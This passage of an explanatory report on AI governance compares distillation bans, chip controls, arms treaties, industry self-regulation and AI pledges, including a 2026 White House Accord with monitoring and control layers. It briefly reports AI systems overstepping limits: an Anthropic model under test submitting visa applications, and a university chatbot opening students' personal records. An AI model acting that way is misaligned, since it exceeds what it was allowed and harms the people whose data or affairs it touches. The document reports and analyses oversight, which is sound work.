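The evidence of breaches comes mostly from the companies that complain of them. The announcement from Banks' office cites public reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from American models. Fraud on that scale suggests an organised effort, but it doesn't show how much the copiers learned. Ten million answers averaging 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would total 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain a large model. But a model can learn far more from a stronger model's worked solutions than from ordinary text of the same length, so the copiers could still have learned a lot. An outside evaluator with access to the accusers' records could at least confirm the number of accounts and who ran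 them.

A developer can do little alone, because a copier whose account it closes can open another with a competitor. Google and other supporters of the Senate bill therefore want companies to share warnings. But an agreement among companies to refuse a customer may be an illegal boycott under antitrust law. The bill protects the exchange of warnings but says this protection does not permit boycotts, so companies might be able to share a list of suspicious accounts and still have to decide separately whether to close them.

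People subject to bans on distillation see a double standard. American developers trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, and authors and newspapers have sued several of them for using it without permission. The cases differ legally, because a customer who distils a model has usually accepted terms that forbid it, but the complaint of unfairness has some merit.

Whether a ban on distillation slows the race depends on how the leader uses its advantage. One of the October bill's sponsors told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. If so, a successful ban would make being ahead more profitable and give American developers more reason to race one another. It would also lengthen their lead over China. If followers needed twelve months to catch up instead of eight, American developers would, by Amodei's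 reasoning, have four more months for safety work, but only if they agreed or were required to use the time that way.

### Chip controls

US chip rules restrict who may buy or use advanced AI chips. They bind American chip makers and resellers, but their purpose is to limit Chinese developers. A January 2026 rule covers sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Office of Senator Jim Banks says the rule incorporates the main principles of his earlier proposal, which would give American companies access to advanced chips before exporters could sell them to China. In July, the Senate's defence bill was due to include three further proposals on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to an article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) reposted. Congress was still weighing stricter controls in early December, The Washington Sun reported.

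Breaches are easier to document than distillation, because chips are physical goods that pass through ports and warehouses. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. But much of the access that lawmakers objected to was legal. Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November partly closed this gap by requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by Morrison Foerster.

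The Chinese government has repeatedly accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. American lawmakers give it some grounds for this view. When Banks introduced his bill with Schiff, he called AI a race that "America can't afford to lose". A rule meant to slow everyone would also not need to be stricter for one country. Supporters reply that the controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from a hostile government, and that an equal rule would be pointless if China did not obey it.

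There is some evidence that the export controls slow the Chinese developers they target. The Business Times reported in November, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rules relaxed has a reason to emphasise the damage. The controls do not limit how fast American developers can move, and may even speed them up, since chips that exporters cannot sell to China remain available to American buyers.

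A handicap can still slow the race if the leader uses its longer lead to be careful. But it can also make the follower more reckless, like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model that races while the leader pauses. The United States might also relax the controls in exchange for Chinese limits on training that inspectors can check, but this would work only if China believed that the controls would end once it complied.

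## What treaties, industry bodies and AI pledges have achieved

Rival governments have made agreements of this kind before, mostly about weapons, and some industries have tried to regulate themselves. These cases show how limits work outside models and laboratories, although each differs from AI in some important way.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than any of them wanted to pay for. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped each navy's total battleship tonnage and limited any new battleship to 35,000 tons. It also barred the five countries from starting new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

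The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the battleship race. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, some of them half built. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but foreign attachés and spies could watch the shipyards, where a battleship took about three years to build. It also set no penalty, but a navy that broke the limit could expect its rivals to start building again.

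The race moved to cruisers, which are smaller and faster. The treaty allowed each cruiser up to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could have. All five navies began building cruisers close to the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers, and only in 1930 did a second treaty, signed in London, cap the total:

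| | Battleships, 1922 limit (tons) | Cruisers with 8-inch guns, 1930 limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 180,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 108,400 |
| France | 175,000 | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | None |

Japan then built large cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, which the new cap did not cover, and designed them to take 8-inch guns later. It fitted the larger guns before it entered the Second World War.

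An oversized ship was harder to detect than an extra one. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* stopped at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British dockyard discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Without that chance discovery, Britain would have had to rely on Italy's own figures. Japan had already given notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

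The treaty therefore delayed one kind of race by nearly fifteen years. A similar cap on computing power for AI training would probably lose its effect sooner. Better design could make a 35,000-ton battleship only somewhat more powerful. But if algorithms kept improving at the rate assumed earlier, so that the same training needed a third as much computing power each year, a developer at a fixed cap could do the equivalent of 81 times as much training after four years. Training is also quicker than building a battleship, and harder to see from outside.

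### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons. States may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto an investigation.

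The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, and Russia faced almost no penalty for it.

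A closed state hid a project with a huge staff for about fifteen years, which weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers.

Distrust helped cause the breach. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had ended its biological weapons programme, although it had done so in 1969. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this was a game of Trust in which one side expected the other to race.

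AI research is more like biology than shipbuilding, because the same laboratory, staff and equipment can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. The chips needed for frontier training are easier to detect than a fermenter. But the United States gave up biological weapons partly because it doubted their military value, whereas a developer that gave up a stronger model would lose something it badly wants.

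### Missiles under inspection

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them (1,846 Soviet and 846 American). Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and monitored the gates of one factory in each country for thirteen years.

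The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, also made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so American inspectors X-rayed missile containers leaving the factory. The Soviet Union accepted the X-ray machine only with limits on which part of a missile it could show.

A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier because finding a single missile was enough to prove a breach. Under a limit of 500, they would also have had to account for the others.

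Both countries kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. China, which had not signed, built a large force of the banned types. The inspections ended in 2001. According to the American government, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile in about 2008. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Russia lost the treaty's limits on American missiles but kept its own new missile.

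Few limits on AI could be total bans. A rule-maker might forbid all use of AI to design biological weapons, the kind of agreement that Amodei considers most feasible, but a limit on the speed of AI development would always allow some development. Destroying a model also proves less than destroying a missile, because its owner may have kept a copy.

### What inspectors see besides compliance

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom make such agreements, even though both sides could save the cost of an arms race, because the inspections needed to prove compliance also reveal each side's weaknesses to the other. If proving compliance requires more inspection than a state can safely allow, the two sides will arm instead.

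Suppose a limit would benefit a state by 10 units, and inspections need at least a 40% chance of catching a breach to deter one. Stricter inspections catch more breaches but also expose more secrets. If inspections with a detection chance of *t* reduce the inspected state's security by 30*t* units, that state will accept a detection chance of at most 33%, which is too low to deter a breach. The two sides cannot agree, although both want the limit. If a better method exposed half as much, the loss would be 15*t* units, and any detection chance between 40% and 67% would satisfy both sides.

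Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. By their count, these cases make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors partly because Saddam Hussein feared that what they learned would help the United States attack him. The fear was reasonable, because American planners reportedly used information from the inspections to choose targets in 1998.

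The argument helps explain why the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, after six years of talks. American officials said that visits would miss cheats while exposing drug companies' trade secrets and the country's biological defences. The argument also explains why satellites were so useful to the superpowers, which could count missile silos without sending anyone inside. It does not explain every failure, because a state that expects to win a race may refuse a limit however discreet the inspectors are.

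Exposure from inspections may be worse for AI than for missiles. A missile inspector learns where a missile is, but evidence about AI research can help a rival build its next model, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's report. Limits on visible things such as chips are therefore easier to agree on than limits on algorithms. The problem is smaller within one country, where a regulator can keep each developer's secrets.

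### Two industries that policed themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in 1988 the main American trade association made its members join a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and emergencies. For more than a decade each company assessed itself, with no compulsory outside check.

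*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' factories, adjusting for each factory's size and type of work. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without sanctions attracts companies that want its reputation without its costs.

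Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that the programme cut accidents by roughly two thirds. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers might likewise police themselves well against failures that hurt their customers or leak their models, but badly against risks that fall on everyone else.

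American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other operators, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The grades are not public, but the operators' chief executives see them at a closed annual meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

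The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant, reinforces INPO's peer pressure. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect until the commission acted. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leaders were to blame, and the two top executives left.

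Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The decline can't all be attributed to INPO, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at any plant could have closed them all. The Hugging Face incident led to demands for rules on the whole AI industry, so AI developers share some of that danger. But most nuclear operators were regional monopolies and could tell one another about their mistakes without losing customers. If Anthropic told OpenAI about its mistakes, OpenAI could use them to win customers. Reactors also changed slowly enough for inspectors to learn what good practice was.

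### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The most developed proposal for an industry body in AI comes from Google DeepMind. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called in July 2026 for an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokerage firms. As Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the plan, it would work like this:

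1. The leading developers pay for the body. Its board includes independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.
2. The body sets benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, and writes the tests for them.
3. Developers voluntarily submit a model at least 30 days before release. Government laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
4. Once the tests have proved useful, passing them becomes compulsory for any model that a company wants to distribute in the United States, including foreign ones.

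The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the tests revealed a major risk, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). This is the part of the proposal most likely to cause trouble under antitrust law.

The idea quickly won support from people who rarely agree. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, and Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. The administration considered putting the body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already oversees FINRA. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies.

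FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply fully. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors about high-risk firms by labelling them "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms in securities cases, counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

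Yet FINRA can close a brokerage that deals with the public by expelling it, because the law requires such firms to be members. The AI body would lack this power at first. The June executive order that set up classified testing of frontier models also gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Someone also has to set standards, pass on failed results and make developers fix what the testers find.

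Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a precise timetable for making them compulsory. Without one, the tests might never become compulsory, because the developers who fund the body would help decide when the tests had been shown to work, and they would lose from compulsory testing.

The number of members also weakens the comparison. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one and lose little of its fee income. If six developers shared an AI body's costs equally, each could threaten to withdraw a sixth of its budget. A rule on distribution would also not cover a model that a government or company built only for its own use.

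Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) gives his timetable as "months". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing the body in September. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), it was still only an option in October, which the chair of a new White House task force could permit the industry to take up.

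### Three years of AI pledges

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but no developer paused. The letter included no way to measure how powerful a system was, and nobody had agreed to check compliance or penalise violations. Elon Musk signed it the same month he founded xAI, a new competitor.

A few weeks later, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If he had signed the letter, OpenAI would have appeared fully compliant without changing its plans.

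The next pledges were less demanding. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release, protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced Apple as the sixteenth in July 2024.

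Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They wrote a detailed checklist for each commitment and looked for public evidence that each company had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

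The study shows that the public could not tell whether most companies were keeping this promise two years after the first of them made it. A zero means that a company had published no evidence, though it may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and a firm that publishes many documents can score well without being safer.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was close to a prohibition, but each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether its models exceeded them.

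Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so a demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The grades don't measure whether the companies followed their frameworks.

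Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. No body existed to settle the dispute, and Google faced no consequences beyond some bad publicity.

The pledges made it easier for state legislators to later make publishing a framework a legal duty, backed by fines, because companies had already written some. There is no sign that the pledges slowed development.

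Demands for a slowdown have since grown. According to Anna August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates called for one in July 2026. August, a professional auditor of AI systems, does not expect a pause, because no company or country can risk stopping first. She would require three measures that would not slow anyone down: registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports by a legal deadline, and audits that include systems still under test.

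One of her own audits illustrates the need. A chatbot that a university had commissioned to answer general questions began opening students' personal records. Engineers noticed and fixed the fault, but no rule required them to record it, so nobody outside the university would have known if it had not invited her to do the audit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for SpaceX, Huang for Nvidia, and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

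Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control to which the companies agreed:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
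- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord provides for monitoring but leaves out almost all the other elements of a prohibition described earlier. It sets no limit on speed or capability, so a company cannot breach it by racing. It also creates no penalty and names no one to decide whether a company has complied, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks presented it as a success, while Amodei called it only "a start".

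In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) discusses a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" by the White House and some of the leading AI companies. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the Accord. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is one of Clayton's deputies. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

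That week its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic model under test that had submitted visa applications. But the October meeting covered no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It was therefore unclear what the leaders would do to a company that ignored them. They did plan a reporting system to warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

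The original Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By the end of | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside |
| December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
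| January 2027 | Adopt at least basic internal standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

The companies also have to draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

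Dates make the pledge easier to check but not much stricter. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor, but a company meets the December deadline just by hiring one, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The wording is softest where a company's own directors would have to act. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January.

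Existing law might make AI pledges somewhat enforceable. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely advertised its compliance with a pledge would risk enforcement, though it could avoid that risk by making no precise claims.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Suppose twenty companies consider a pledge to hire outside auditors, and only the eight that already have them sign. Every signatory then has auditors and no other company does, but the pledge has changed nothing. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway, and that agreements which ask for more need stronger enforcement.

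Jana von Stein found evidence of this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). States that promise the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments mostly keep their word, but much of the promise's apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for differences between the states that signed and those that did not.

American compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is weak evidence that the treaty changed behaviour, because the United States had ended its programme three years before the convention existed. The Washington Naval Treaty is better evidence of an effect. Governments scrapped ships they had already spent money on, and Japan left the treaty system when it wanted a larger fleet than it allowed. Even without the treaty, though, the US Congress might have refused to pay for all the battleships the navy had planned.

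Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Chemical companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would have been biased against the programme. King and Lenox reduced this bias by comparing how fast factories improved. A study of the Accord could do the same by recording what each company did before September 2026 and how quickly it changed afterwards.

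Anthropic and OpenAI would be of little use in such a study, because before the Accord Anthropic had already invited evaluators in and OpenAI had promised to. Google and Meta had also taken part in METR's assessment of internal AI agents that spring. SpaceX and Nvidia were not in that assessment, so they are more informative. If both have independent auditors with real access by February, the Accord is probably part of the reason.

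Even that would be weak evidence, since there are only six signatories and no comparable group that stayed out. Observers would learn more the first time an auditor seriously objected to a profitable model, because the company would then have to choose between keeping its pledge and making money from the model.
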